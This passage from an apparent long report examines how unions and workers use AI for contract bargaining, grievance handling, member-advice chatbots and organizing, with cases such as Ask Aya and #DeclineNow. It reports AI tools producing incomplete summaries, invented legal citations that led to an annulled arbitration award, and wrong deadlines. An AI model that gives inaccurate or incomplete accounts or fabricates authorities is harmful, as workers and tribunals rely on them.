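Overtime has the opposite effect. Someone who works 200 hours of it a year at time and a half would earn another $252 over three years under the 4 percent offer, which roughly doubles the gap. Health insurance can outweigh all of this. If the same package raises a worker's premiums by $50 a month, the worker pays $1,800 more over three years, about seven times the difference between the two offers.

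AI can set up these calculations in a spreadsheet in minutes and rerun them for every job title. It is more likely to make a wrong assumption than an arithmetic error. If a model treats "4 percent" as 4 percent every year, which the employer didn't offer, the three-year gain comes out as $14,354, and the figure is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Someone has to check when each raise starts, who qualifies for the one-time payment, and whether overtime and pension contributions go up with the new rate. Working out one real employee's pay by hand is a good test of the whole spreadsheet.

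### Drafting language and tracking offers

Once the committee knows what it wants, a model can draft a clause from examples in other agreements. This works best when the model retrieves the examples from a collection of contracts, because the negotiators can then see where the wording came from and ask the other union how it has worked. A borrowed clause may depend on a definition elsewhere in its original agreement. It may also clash with the new agreement's management rights clause, or use a phrase that arbitrators have long read narrowly. A lawyer or experienced representative should read the draft as part of the whole agreement, because an arbitrator would.

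Offers arrive in pieces over weeks of bargaining, and some are conditional. An employer may agree to five more sick days only if the union drops its scheduling proposal. A model that summarizes the notes could easily omit the condition and record "employer agreed to five sick days". The committee's record needs the date and exact text of each offer, any conditions, and whether the offer is open, withdrawn or agreed.

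When a new contract draft arrives, ordinary document-comparison software marks every changed word, including a "shall" replaced by "may". A language model is better at explaining what a change would do, but it might skip one that seems minor. It makes sense to run the comparison first and then ask the model about each marked change.

### Management's tools

Employers are preparing in much the same way. Morgan Lewis' *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026) describes how the law firm thinks the employers it represents can use AI. One tool compares all of a company's union contracts to find inconsistencies it could use in bargaining. For example, if eleven of a company's plants have accepted ten-hour shifts, its negotiators can cite this when bargaining at the twelfth. Another tool compares public agreements across an industry. A third catalogues proposals, information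 requests and messages during the talks, and a model can draft clauses from a "contract bank" of language that favours management.

The law firm Morgan Lewis calls contract analysis one of the most practical and defensible uses of AI in labour relations. It warns that software that reads employees' messages to judge morale may count as illegal surveillance, and that virtual focus groups may amount to bargaining directly with workers instead of through their union. It also warns that employers who use AI to look for pay compression, where experienced workers earn little more than new ones, may find unfair pay gaps that lead to legal claims or come up in bargaining. The firm wants professionals to check AI output before anyone uses it in negotiations. It reports that experiments with summaries, drafts and bargaining analysis went well, but it gives no error rates and has a commercial interest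 because it sells legal advice.

An older example shows why those checks matter for employers too. In Labor Relations Ink's *Analyzing A Union Contract* (2023), management-side consultants gave a real agreement to the chatbot Claude and asked how the company could improve it. The model suggested lower raises, fewer holidays and weaker seniority rights. It called the 11 holidays "above average" without citing any comparison. It also proposed shortening the three-year term to gain flexibility, but the agreement barred strikes during the term, so this would have let the workers strike sooner. Its first summary reported 2 percent raises in 2024 and 2025, and only a later answer mentioned that these were merit raises, which usually depend on a manager's opinion. Today's models would probably do better, but their proposals, however confident they sound, still need review by someone who knows why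 the clauses are there.

### The right to ask for information

Contract databases don't contain the employer's payroll data, but US labour law lets the union get much of it. The employer's duty to bargain in good faith includes providing information that the union needs to represent the workers. The Labor Board presumes that facts about people in the bargaining unit are relevant, including their pay, hours, job titles and benefits. The union has to explain why it needs most other information, such as the pay of staff outside the unit or a contract with a software supplier.

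A union usually has no right to see the company's profit figures. But under a 1956 Supreme Court decision involving Truitt Manufacturing, an employer that says it can't afford a raise may have to back this up with financial records. Employers' lawyers therefore advise their clients to say that they don't want to pay more, or that they need to stay competitive. Those statements usually don't trigger the duty, so a union negotiator should write down the employer's exact words.

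In Britain, a recognized union can ask for information if lacking it would seriously hinder bargaining, and can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee if the employer refuses.

A precise request gets more useful answers. The union might ask for a spreadsheet with one row per worker, showing job title, hire date, base rate, regular and overtime hours, premiums and health plan for the past two years. Unions share sample requests, mostly for talks about new technology. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) publishes questions for employers, and IATSE Local 729, part of the stage and film workers' union, lists a sample request about AI written by the lawyer David Rosenfeld. Both tell users to edit the text for their own situation. This advice matters more now that a chatbot can produce 200 questions in a minute, because a request that long gives the employer an excuse to object and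 delay.

This right can be slow to enforce. If the employer refuses or sends only part of the data, the union can file a charge with the Labor Board, but an order may come long after the talks have ended. The employer can also raise privacy concerns, though it normally has to discuss a solution, such as replacing names with numbers, instead of refusing. Committees should therefore request the data months before the old agreement expires.

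### If both sides have the same tools

Suppose the hotel and its union now buy the same software, which cuts the reading time for each comparable agreement from three hours to 30 minutes. The union previously had time to read five agreements and can now read all 20 in ten hours. The hotel's lawyers would have read all 20 anyway, so they save time but learn nothing new. For this kind of work, the same tools help the side with fewer staff more. A national union may even be better informed than the employer, because it has bargained with hundreds of employers and each employer knows mainly its own contracts. Large law firms can offset some of this advantage because they see many clients' agreements.

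Costing works differently because it depends on payroll data that the employer holds. Suppose the union represents 400 workers on $28 an hour and proposes double time after ten hours in a shift, instead of time and a half. Each extra hour would cost the employer another $14. Together, the workers do 96,000 shifts a year. If 5 percent of these run an hour over, the proposal costs $67,200 a year, and if 15 percent do, it costs $201,600. The employer can look up the real figure. Without the payroll data, the union's software can only base its calculations on a guess, and the union may trade away something valuable because it believes an inflated estimate. With the data, the same software can go through all 96,000 shifts in an afternoon, which a small local could hardly have done by hand. A successful information request therefore does more to reduce the employer's advantage than a better AI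 model would.

No published study seems to have tested reliance on AI advice in real collective bargaining, but experiments in which AI negotiates by itself give some clues. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of its Claude model bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it for $38. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

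People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had tried both models, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. A union that uses a free chatbot against an employer with the best available model might not notice either. But a few subscriptions to a good model for the months of bargaining cost far less than a lawyer, so most unions could close this gap if they knew about it.

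A good record against one opponent may not carry over to another. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other over supply contracts, and the gains were uneven. GPT-5.2 kept 37.9 percent of the gains as a buyer when it faced a copy of itself, but this showed only how two identical bargainers divide the money. When pairs of different models fell short of the best possible deal, the cause was almost always poor contract terms rather than collapsed talks. A supplier's claim that its AI is a "strong negotiator" therefore means little unless the supplier also says which opponents it faced.

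People can also use AI as an adviser, as a coach that comments on their own ideas, or as a delegate that bargains for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared these uses in a three-player trading game where everyone had access to the same kind of help. Delegating had an advantage, and the study examined whether people's changes to the AI's proposals explained it. A union has good reasons to give up that advantage, because its negotiators will have to work with the same managers after the talks and answer to members who will vote on the result.

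The most worrying finding for a committee is that models largely ignored leverage when negotiating a sale. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's fallback was and how urgently it needed a deal, but sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. A committee that asked one of these models for an opening demand might get the same figure whether 95 percent of members were ready to strike or 40 percent. Newer models may handle this better, and a committee can test one in ten minutes by asking for advice twice, changing only the strike vote.

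## Enforcing the contract: grievances and members' questions

Suppose a gas technician with 14 years at her company volunteers for an eight-hour Saturday shift, and her supervisor gives it to a colleague with six years. Under their collective agreement, overtime goes to the most senior qualified volunteer. At time and a half on $40 an hour, she has lost $480. In the US, she would normally have to use the agreement's grievance procedure before she could sue for it.

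### From complaint to arbitration

Procedures differ between agreements, but hers (invented, like the shift) is fairly typical:

| Step | Union's deadline | Main evidence | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The steward files the grievance and meets the supervisor | Five working days after the shift (ten until a side letter changed it) | Seniority list, overtime sheet, her own account | The supervisor |
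| 2. Written appeal | Five working days after the supervisor's answer | The clause, the facts and the remedy she wants | A department manager |
| 3. Final meeting | Ten working days after the manager's answer | Earlier settlements and how the company usually assigns overtime | The head of labour relations |
| 4. Arbitration | 30 days after the final answer | Witnesses, documents and legal arguments | A neutral arbitrator |

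Management decides the first three steps, but many grievances settle at those steps because arbitration is slow and expensive for both sides. After each refusal, the union chooses whether to appeal, and the technician usually can't go to arbitration without the union.

In some cases the supervisor has to speak first. For example, a boss who refuses a vacation request must tell the union why, according to the electrical workers' union UE. When the steward has to state the case, UE recommends simply saying what happened and leaving out theories. A steward who claims that a job went to the company treasurer's fishing partner will end up arguing about whether that is true.

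A good case can also fail because of incomplete paperwork. Under the University of California's *UC/UAW Grievance Form* (2025), a grievance that lacks any required information may go no further. At arbitration, the union would have to prove that the company broke the overtime clause. If the company had dismissed the technician, it would normally have to prove just cause.

Delays in the grievance process favour the employer. At UPS, panels with equal numbers of union and company representatives hear many cases, and management can deadlock a panel so that the worker waits months for an arbitrator. *Taking on Unfair Discipline*, by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union, argues that the threat of this wait pushes members into accepting suspensions they could have fought. Software that speeds up case preparation does not shorten the wait.

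Unions may also have to handle more of these cases. Law and the Workplace's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026) reports that the US Labor Department's chief lawyer has told its attorneys to prioritize non-union workplaces, on the grounds that unions can look after their own members. Labor Board prosecutors also appear to be leaving more cases to grievance procedures, according to agency data reported in Ryan's *Deferrals Trending Up At NLRB Under Guidance Memo* (2026).

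### Turning old files into evidence

For the technician's case, a language model could build a timeline from her text messages, the schedule and the overtime sheet. Each entry should link to its source, such as "Thursday 4:10 pm, volunteered by text". The timeline may be most useful for revealing missing evidence. If there is no record that the supervisor saw her text before assigning the shift, the steward knows to ask about that at the first meeting.

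The model could also search the union's files for similar grievances. It might find eleven earlier cases of skipped overtime, seven of which ended in back pay, and the steward could use those results to decide what to ask for. But unions and employers often settle on the condition that neither side can cite the settlement later, so a person has to check which of the seven the union may cite.

Utility Workers Local 1-2, which has nearly 8,000 members, has used AI to prepare its files for this kind of search. According to Dillon, Steve D'Auria, the local's secretary-treasurer and a former steward, pushed for the system because he knew how long representatives spent hunting for information. The software went through years of grievance files and extracted the dates, contract articles, worksites, supervisors, requested remedies and settlement terms. It then filled in a standard record for each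 case, so staff don't have to retype the information.

The union hopes these records will reveal patterns, such as a burst of discipline under one supervisor, repeated safety violations in a department, workers regularly passed over for overtime, or a contract article that managers keep misapplying. It could then train stewards, change its bargaining priorities or step in before the next dispute. Dillon gives no examples of patterns the system has found and no figures on hours saved or cases won.

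Such patterns need careful interpretation. If one supervisor has 12 grievances from 120 workers and another has six from 30, the second has twice the grievance rate despite the lower count. A department with no grievances may have a fair manager, or it may have no steward and workers who are afraid to file.

Drafting with AI is quick but risky, because a model may add a motive nobody has evidence for, or legal support that doesn't exist. In November 2025, California State University filed a brief with the state's public-sector labour board, arguing that student resident assistants weren't employees with bargaining rights. According to Mastagni Law (2025), the brief relied on a real 1981 court decision but gave wrong page numbers and invented quotations. These errors are typical of language models, so a union should check the other side's citations as well as its own.

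Arbitrators can make the same mistake. A Quebec court annulled an award in favour of a Montreal health authority because every legal reference in it was "non-existent and hallucinatory", as Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* reports. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities and trusted what it supplied. The court gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The dispute wasn't a union grievance, but if a grievance award were annulled this way, a worker who had already waited months would need a new hearing.

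### Chatbots that answer members

Most members never file a grievance, but many have questions about holiday pay or choosing vacation dates. Local 18007, another Utility Workers local, decided to build a contract chatbot after its business manager, Sean Gaurige, talked with D'Auria at a union conference in 2025. Dillon describes the general design as a search assistant limited to the local's own agreement, side agreements, settlements and policies. It would answer routine questions, cite the clause and send complicated cases to a steward. Members might open it from a QR code on a bulletin board. This is still a plan, with no published results.

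The British teachers' union NASUWT has tried a narrower tool. TUC Digital Lab reports that the union's chatbot could answer only from text the union had already approved, on one of its website's advice pages. Teachers can't easily phone during lessons, so calls pile up at lunchtime and when school closes. The chatbot answers basic questions so that advisers are free for urgent ones, but it doesn't advise on individual cases. The developers spent a lot of time with contact-centre staff, partly so that the chatbot would detect signs that a teacher might be suffering bullying and direct them to help. TUC Digital Lab explains the design but gives no figures on accuracy or waiting times.

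Published numbers exist for only one of these chatbots. SEIU 503, a local of the Service Employees International Union in Oregon, worked with The Workers Lab, a nonprofit that had taken over the team behind WorkIt, the chatbot that Australian organizers used. *Now Open for Business* (John, 2024) announced a tool for the local's 72,000 members. The union first introduced it to more than 400 worker leaders, and over 77 percent of them used it, according to The Workers Lab's *Technology for the Labor Movement*. That share is high, but worker leaders were among the people most likely to try the tool.

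The union then launched the tool, called CIRCUIT, for its homecare workers in 2025. According to The Workers Lab's *Technology Case Studies*, CIRCUIT handled more than 3,700 conversations in its first six months, and an average of 21 people a month joined the union through a link in the chat. That is about one new member for every 29 conversations. The union has since decided to extend CIRCUIT to all its members and add a second assistant for the staff who help them.

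These figures come from the developer and show that people used the chatbot, but not how often its answers were right or how many of the new members would have joined anyway. *Doing Our Part to Fuel Organizing Right Now* (Haro, 2025) reports that union leaders can write and correct the answers through a dashboard, which also shows them what members are asking about. Any correction or mistake they make therefore reaches every member who later asks the same question.

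### A missed deadline

Suppose the technician's union also has a chatbot. Her supervisor gave away the shift on Saturday, 7 March. On Tuesday she asks the chatbot how long she has to file a grievance, and it replies that she has ten working days, citing Article 12.2. She gathers her text messages and files the following Tuesday, the seventh working day. The company rejects the grievance because a side letter had cut the limit to five days.

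The chatbot took its answer from Article 12.2, which says "a grievance must be filed within ten working days" and closely matches her question. The side letter says only "in Article 12.2, replace ten with five", so the search ranked it far below the article, and the model never received it. Checking the citation wouldn't have exposed the error, because the article does say ten days.

The union can try to save the case by showing that the company has often accepted late grievances, or by asking it to waive the limit. If neither works, she loses her $480 however strong her claim is. A worker who made the same mistake after a dismissal could lose her job for good.

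Such mistakes can matter even if they are rare. If 5 percent of 3,700 conversations over six months were about deadlines and the chatbot got 2 percent of those wrong, about four workers would get a wrong deadline.

The best fix is to merge every side letter into one current text before the chatbot searches anything. Each document should also have a start date, an end date and a note of what it replaces, so that the software can exclude expired text and show the date with its answer. *AI Contract Chatbots for Unions*, a guide from Union Impact, which sells union software, lists old contracts appearing in live answers as a warning sign and recommends recording who reviewed a risky answer.

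When the chatbot finds no current clause that settles the question, it should reply that it found no answer. For deadlines, discipline and dismissal, it should also pass the question to a named steward that day and tell the worker not to wait. The union can test this with 50 questions whose answers it already knows, including ten that depend on side letters, and repeat the test after every change to the agreement. Members will stop using the chatbot if it refuses too often, so it makes sense for it to be less cautious about vacation dates than about deadlines.

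Some sellers promise much more than this. An endorsement in myUnionIQ's *Built by a Firefighter, for Every Union* says members get information "instantly, accurately, and at any hour of the day". The service costs a 400-member local $4,788 a year, or about $12 a member. Before paying, the local should test the service with a question about a clause that a side letter has changed.

### The duty of fair representation

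The technician might now blame her union. A recognized US union controls most workers' access to arbitration, and in return the law imposes on it a duty of fair representation. The union must not treat anyone in the bargaining unit, member or not, arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. *Union Violated Fair-Representation Duty* (Clark, 2020) summarizes this three-part test.

A union doesn't have to take every grievance to arbitration or win the ones it takes. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a union may not arbitrarily ignore a good grievance or handle it perfunctorily. But in 1990 the Court said that mere negligence isn't a breach of the union's duty. Bad faith is even harder to prove. One federal appeals court requires "fraud, deceitful action, or dishonest conduct", according to *Section 9 Proof of Liability*.

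Courts give unions wide discretion in deciding whether to contest a dismissal. A fire chief at a Michigan paper mill lost his job for allegedly threatening colleagues, and sued because his union wouldn't contest the dismissal. He said the union had never interviewed him. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him in October 2025 because the union's representative had acted on reports that colleagues felt unsafe, according to Law360's *Thomas Schramm v. Neenah Paper Michigan, Inc., et al*. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear what appears to be the same case, according to Mealey's *Petitions Involving Worker Disclosures, Unions, More Denied By Supreme Court* (2026).

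Unions have less discretion when they mislead a worker. In *American Postal Workers Union, Local 512* (2026), the NLRB considered the case of a postal worker whose representative repeatedly led her to believe he had filed grievances over her dismissal. The Board found that the union had breached its duty. It also let her bring the charge after the usual six-month deadline because he had misled her.

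Unions are sometimes liable for missing deadlines. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit held a union liable for filing for arbitration too late, because the mistake had ended a dismissed worker's claim. Unions elsewhere have often avoided liability by showing that they had just lost a file. According to the National Law Review, a former Labor Board general counsel wanted to treat such errors as gross negligence unless the union had a reasonable tracking system that failed for an identifiable reason. His memo didn't bind the Board, but *Helping Locals Navigate Proposed Change to National Labor Standards* (2019), from the large union UFCW, responded by recommending software that warns representatives when appeals are due, which a basic calendar program can do without AI.

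No court or labour board seems to have ruled on a case in which a union lost or dropped a grievance because of AI. The technician would probably struggle to show more than negligence, at least outside the Ninth Circuit. Her case would be much stronger if three members had already told the union that the chatbot was giving the wrong deadline and the union had left it running.

A union would also take a serious risk if it let a model score grievances and dropped those with low scores unread, because that looks a lot like perfunctory handling. Canadian law has a similar duty. HR Law Canada reports that, according to Alberta's labour board, a union meets it by investigating, hearing the worker's side, putting "its mind to the merits" and reaching a reasoned judgment. A model can help with the investigation, but a representative who accepts its summary without opening the file hasn't really considered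 the merits.

### Members or customers?

Dillon expects union leaders to use the time they save to investigate cases and engage members. Assuming each of SEIU 503's 3,700 chatbot conversations replaced a ten-minute phone call, the chatbot would have saved about 617 hours in six months, or 24 hours a week, which is more than half of a full-time job. But the union could either use those hours to work on a backlog of grievances or leave a vacant post unfilled. None of the unions has published data on how it used the time.

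The opposing worry is that automated service turns members into customers who pay dues and expect answers but don't take part. Grievance handlers talk to members more than any other representatives do, and UAW's *The Grievance Committee* (2025) says they become "the face of our union". If a chatbot answers members' questions, fewer members will meet their grievance handler, and the union will lose an easy way to start the one-on-one conversations that recruiting depends on.

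How much a union loses depends on what the chatbot replaces. Some unions moved these conversations off the shop floor before AI came along. At SEIU 521, a California local, members send questions by phone or web form to a central team of contract specialists, according to the local's *Member Resource Center*. A chatbot that answers some of those questions replaces few conversations between colleagues.

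A union's own chatbot might also replace ChatGPT for some members. Mondaq's *Use of AI criticised by FWC* reports that a former employee in Australia used ChatGPT to help with a legal claim against his employer and filed it almost 900 days after a 21-day limit. His case had other problems, but the tribunal's deputy president criticized his use of AI. Members who can't reach a steward at 11 pm will probably ask a chatbot, and one that draws on their agreement is safer. TUC Digital Lab wonders whether convincing free advice will also make people see less value in joining a union. SEIU 503's sign-ups suggest that a union's own chatbot can recruit some of these people, though joining through a link is little evidence that they will ever come to a meeting.

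The case for automation looks good for routine questions but much weaker for a complaint about a manager's decision. A chatbot with a correct deadline would have told the technician to file by Friday. A good steward would also have asked who else had missed out on overtime, and might have found four colleagues with the same complaint. The University of California's *Grievance Procedure* for another of its unions requires a group grievance to name, at the first step, every worker it covers. With a five-day limit, the steward would need to have those conversations that week. A dashboard might show that five people had asked about overtime, but somebody would still have to talk to them.

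## Reaching workers who have no shared workplace

A house cleaner with five clients can't look for colleagues with the same complaint in one workplace, as the gas technician's steward could. Her clients are scattered across a city, and she may never meet another cleaner. In Anthropic's *Building dignity-driven AI*, Ai-jen Poo, president of the National Domestic Workers Alliance (NDWA), says that "nobody knows you're working there except you and your boss."

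Couriers and ride-hail drivers may work for the same company, but the app sends each of them out alone. An academic interviewed in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay* says gig work has no built-in equivalent of the break room where factory workers used to compare experiences. A freelance translator may have 20 clients a year and compete with people in other countries. Turnover is also high in much of this work, so organizers keep losing contacts.

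US law adds to the difficulty. The National Labor Relations Act excludes domestic workers employed by a household, so a family can dismiss a nanny for trying to organize without breaking that law. The Act also excludes independent contractors, who may even face antitrust claims if they agree on a minimum price, because the law can treat them as competing businesses. Some states have made exceptions. Oregon bargains with publicly funded homecare workers, the members SEIU 503's chatbot first served. Massachusetts and California have given ride-hail drivers a way to bargain.

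AI tools could advise these workers individually, connect them with each other, or help them act together. Most progress so far has been in advice.

### Ask Aya

The NDWA is a membership organization for nannies, house cleaners and home care workers. It isn't a union and can't negotiate a collective agreement with two million households. Its chatbot, Ask Aya, helps a worker negotiate with her own employer.

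The Alliance asked more than 1,000 workers which problem to solve before it settled on AI. It took a group of elected worker leaders to San Francisco to question technology companies. Its national assembly then ratified principles, including that any AI tool must be optional, protect workers' privacy and stay under their control.

*How the National Domestic Workers Alliance is Using AI to Build Power*, an account by the GitLab Foundation, one of the project's funders, describes how the tool fits its answers to each worker. When a worker logs in, the software reads her state and type of work from her profile. It then retrieves the parts of a legal collection that apply to her and answers from those, so a nanny in New Jersey and a cleaner in Texas can ask the same question and get different answers. This makes the model less likely to quote another state's minimum wage, but someone still has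 to update the collection whenever a state changes its law.

Ask Aya also offers contract templates, pricing guidance and practice for difficult conversations. A cleaner named Leydy learned from it that her pay of $15 an hour was below her state's minimum wage. She rehearsed what to say and negotiated a raise to $17. The law already entitled her to at least part of that raise. Levey (2026) reports in *Domestic workers have secured landmark protections, but claiming them remains a gamble* that enforcement of such rights is elusive and that migrant workers remain vulnerable, so a worker who knows the law may still have to persuade her employer to follow it.

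Many domestic workers are immigrants, and some have no legal status, so a leaked conversation could do them serious harm. The Alliance doesn't ask about legal status and deletes conversations after seven days. Ask Aya runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic has agreed not to retain any of the data. The Alliance keeps anonymous summaries of what workers ask about, but it has given up most of the records it would need to study what happened to those workers later.

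Ask Aya refers sensitive immigration questions, and cases that may need a lawyer, to attorneys, local groups or the Alliance's staff. Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance’s Use of AI* (2026) notes that limiting how long people talk to a chatbot in this way is unusual.

The Alliance's nannies, cleaners and home care workers each elect a council, and an AI working group meets the product team every month to discuss design and accuracy. Domestic workers also sit on the board, which oversees the rules for AI. Alistair Stephenson, the Alliance's strategy chief, says it would stop building AI products if its workers decided against them. These workers have much more control over software than members of most unions do, though no published account seems to describe them overruling the staff.

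### The beta test and the number of users

Thirty-five English- and Spanish-speaking workers tried Ask Aya before its public launch. Anthropic's *National Domestic Workers Alliance helps domestic workers advocate for better pay* reports that 93 percent applied its advice and 25 percent negotiated a pay increase. It also reports that 61 percent felt they had more influence over their pay, and half felt better prepared to resolve conflicts with an employer.

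Those percentages can't all be shares of 35 people, since half of 35 is 17.5. If every question had the same number of answers, 28 is the only number up to 35 that fits all four results. In that case, seven workers got raises and seven testers didn't answer. Even if the 28 were typical of domestic workers, a sample that small would be compatible with a true rate of raises from about 13 to 43 percent.

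More importantly, the test had no comparison group. Workers who volunteer to try a negotiation tool may already be planning to ask for a raise, and some would have got one without help. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Future of Workforce*, Stephenson says the results of the six-week test were "markedly higher" than those from ordinary chatbots, but he gives no figures for those chatbots. The test is good evidence that workers will act on Ask Aya's advice, but weak evidence of how much the advice raises their pay.

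Ask Aya launched publicly in March 2026 and had about 2,200 users by around August, according to Anthropic. That is about one in a thousand of the 2.2 million US domestic workers. The original target, in the Clinton Foundation's *Unlock Opportunities for Domestic Workers with AI*, was 220,000 users by 2027, as part of a project valued at $6.05 million. The Alliance now aims to reach that number in 36 months, which would require adding about 6,000 users a month, compared with roughly 440 a month in the first five months. A larger rollout is planned, so growth may speed up.

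### What Alianza did with Facebook Messenger

The Alliance had already reached many more people with a simpler chatbot, La Alianza, which sent news and advice in Spanish through Facebook Messenger. The Alliance began developing it in 2018, and it had more than 200,000 subscribers by 2020.

On the evening of 13 March 2020, the chatbot asked 59,159 domestic workers whether they were worried about coronavirus. By the next morning, 11,558 had replied. NDWA Labs' *6 months in crisis* describes the 25 weekly surveys that followed, which went to an average of more than 56,000 workers. Only about 1,300 workers completed a typical survey, though 20,769 gave usable answers at least once over the six months. When response rates fell, the researchers split the sample into four groups and gave each group two weeks off after every two surveys.

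The surveys still provided valuable information about people official statistics often miss. By late March, more than 90 percent of respondents had lost work because of the pandemic, and for six months more than half couldn't pay their rent or mortgage. The Alliance could use the answers to argue for relief, and it included links to help, such as its own emergency fund, at the end of the surveys.

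Alianza grew partly because workers already had Messenger on their phones and knew how to use it. But Facebook controlled Messenger's privacy rules, so the Alliance avoided asking about immigration status there. Ask Aya gives workers much better privacy, but they have to find it, trust it and log in. The Alliance could use Alianza to send people to Ask Aya while keeping sensitive conversations off Facebook.

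### Is better individual bargaining collective action?

Private advice from a chatbot can raise the going rate for cleaners even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 40 cleaners work in one suburb for $20 an hour, and a chatbot tells each of them that $24 is a fair rate. If only one asks for $24, her client can look for a replacement among the other 39. If 30 ask in the same month, replacing any one of them at $20 becomes much harder.

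But each cleaner still has to decide as if she were alone. She doesn't know that 29 others are asking, so the risk of losing her job looks as high as before. If the cleaners acted collectively, she could count on the others, for example because they had all promised not to replace a colleague who was dismissed for asking.

Poo makes a similar distinction. She says that being connected to a collective voice leads to a different outcome from negotiating alone, and that "what we're trying to lead people to is each other." Ask Aya is part of an online membership centre that lists training sessions and support meetings, and the Alliance plans to add ways for workers to connect. The Alliance has published no figures on how many users come to a meeting or join a campaign. Those figures would be a better measure of Ask Aya's value for organizing than the number of raises.

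A raise could also make a worker less interested in a campaign, since she has solved her most urgent problem. Or it could show her that asking works and make her more willing to help others. Nobody seems to have tested which happens more often.

### Dynamo and the work of keeping a campaign going

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for many clients, already had forums for advice, but acting together was harder. Salehi, Irani and colleagues studied these workers for a year and built a website called Dynamo to help them campaign, as they describe in *We Are Dynamo* (2015).

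Workers completed a small task on Mechanical Turk to prove that they worked there, and received a code that let them join Dynamo under a false name. Members proposed ideas and voted on them, and popular ideas became campaigns. In one campaign, workers wrote guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk for research, on matters such as fair pay. In another, they wrote public letters asking Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to see them as people rather than as part of a computer system.

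Most of the difficulty came after people had gathered. Some discussions stalled because everyone waited for someone else to do the next task, and others caused so much conflict that people left. The researchers found that campaigns needed someone to set deadlines for debates, turn suggestions into a draft and keep up members' hopes. A language model could now write that draft in seconds, but it would be much less help in persuading angry members to stay.

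Dynamo also depended on Amazon, the company it was trying to influence. Amazon reportedly closed the account that issued the joining codes, so the site could no longer admit new workers.

### #DeclineNow and how many drivers it takes

In 2019 two drivers for the food delivery company DoorDash, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign to raise pay by refusing low-paying orders. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to someone else for perhaps 25 cents more. They asked other drivers to decline anything below $7 and spread the idea through Facebook groups as #DeclineNow.

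A driver who declines a $4 order gets nothing for it, and the higher offer goes to the next driver. The campaign is therefore an unusually pure case of the free-rider problem in the warehouse example. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when a driver gains by joining.

In the model, an order starts at $4 and goes to a random idle driver. Participants decline it until it reaches $7, while other drivers accept any offer. Each refusal adds 25 cents, so participants have to decline (7 − 4) / 0.25 = 12 times before one of them will take the order. If q is the share of idle drivers who are participants, the chance that the order gets that far without a non-participant taking it is

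q × q × ... × q (13 times) = q¹³.

The chance is about 1 in 8,000 if half of the idle drivers participate, 25 percent if 90 percent do, and 51 percent if 95 percent do. One or two drivers who will accept any order can therefore take most of them.

The supply of drivers matters just as much. Sigg and colleagues assume 60 orders an hour that take half an hour each, enough to keep 30 drivers busy. With 30 drivers or fewer, non-participants are always busy and can't pick up the orders that others decline. A declined order therefore returns to the few idle participants until its pay reaches $7. Each driver delivers two orders an hour, so a participant earns $3 more per order, or $6 more an hour, than a non-participant. After driving costs of $3.60 an order, participants earn $6.80 an hour and non-participants earn 80 cents.

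With 60 drivers, each delivers only one order an hour on average and would clear 40 cents an hour without a campaign. If half of them joined, everyone would gain, but the drivers who stayed out would gain the most. A rough calculation from the model's equations gives about $1 an hour for participants and more than $2 for non-participants.

Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver always gains from the campaign in this model. They also give a condition that guarantees participants will earn more than non-participants when there are too many drivers:

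d < [1 / (1 − α)] × [1 − α(r + R − c) / ((1 − α)(τ − c) + α(r − c))].

d is the number of drivers divided by the number needed, and α is the share of drivers who take part. r is the starting pay, τ is the $7 threshold, and c is the driving cost per order. R is the extra pay that goes to non-participants, averaged over all orders. R depends on α, so the formula doesn't give one percentage for every city.

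The condition arises because a driver can deliver only one order at a time. Suppose 30 orders are under way and 20 of 40 drivers stay out of the campaign. Those 20 can carry at most 20 orders, which leaves ten for the participants. With the same pay and costs, a rough calculation suggests that joining is financially worthwhile once about a third of the 40 drivers take part. With 60 drivers, more than nine in ten would have to take part.

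This is why Sigg and colleagues suggest organizing in shifts. Suppose all 60 drivers join and 30 work at a time. Each driver would earn $6.80 an hour for half the hours, the same total as working all the hours at $3.40. Shifts also remove most of the reward for free-riding, as long as drivers stay off the app when it isn't their turn. New drivers who sign up because pay has improved would weaken the arrangement.

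The real threshold could be higher or lower. Sigg and colleagues had to guess the number of orders, and their model assumes that the company never changes its rule for declined orders. DoorDash also gives advantages to drivers who accept most offers, so drivers lose more by declining than they do in the model. But when orders in the model went only to nearby drivers, a smaller share of drivers had to join. The academic on Marketplace likewise thought that #DeclineNow could work, particularly in small areas such as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, where its founders drove.

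Coordination is another problem, since some drivers will forget or misunderstand the threshold. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies how such mistakes, and several groups acting at once, affect campaigns against algorithms. A tool could collect pledges in one neighbourhood and start the campaign only once enough drivers had signed, which would reduce the risk of being among the first to join. US drivers should still get legal advice before they agree on a price.

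### A digital clubhouse in Denmark

DoorDash drivers found #DeclineNow through Facebook because the company gave them nowhere to meet. A union can negotiate for a place to meet. Hilfr, a Danish platform for home cleaning, signed a collective agreement with the union 3F in 2018. Cleaners who had worked 100 hours through the platform became employees with sick pay, holiday pay and pension contributions, unless they opted out.

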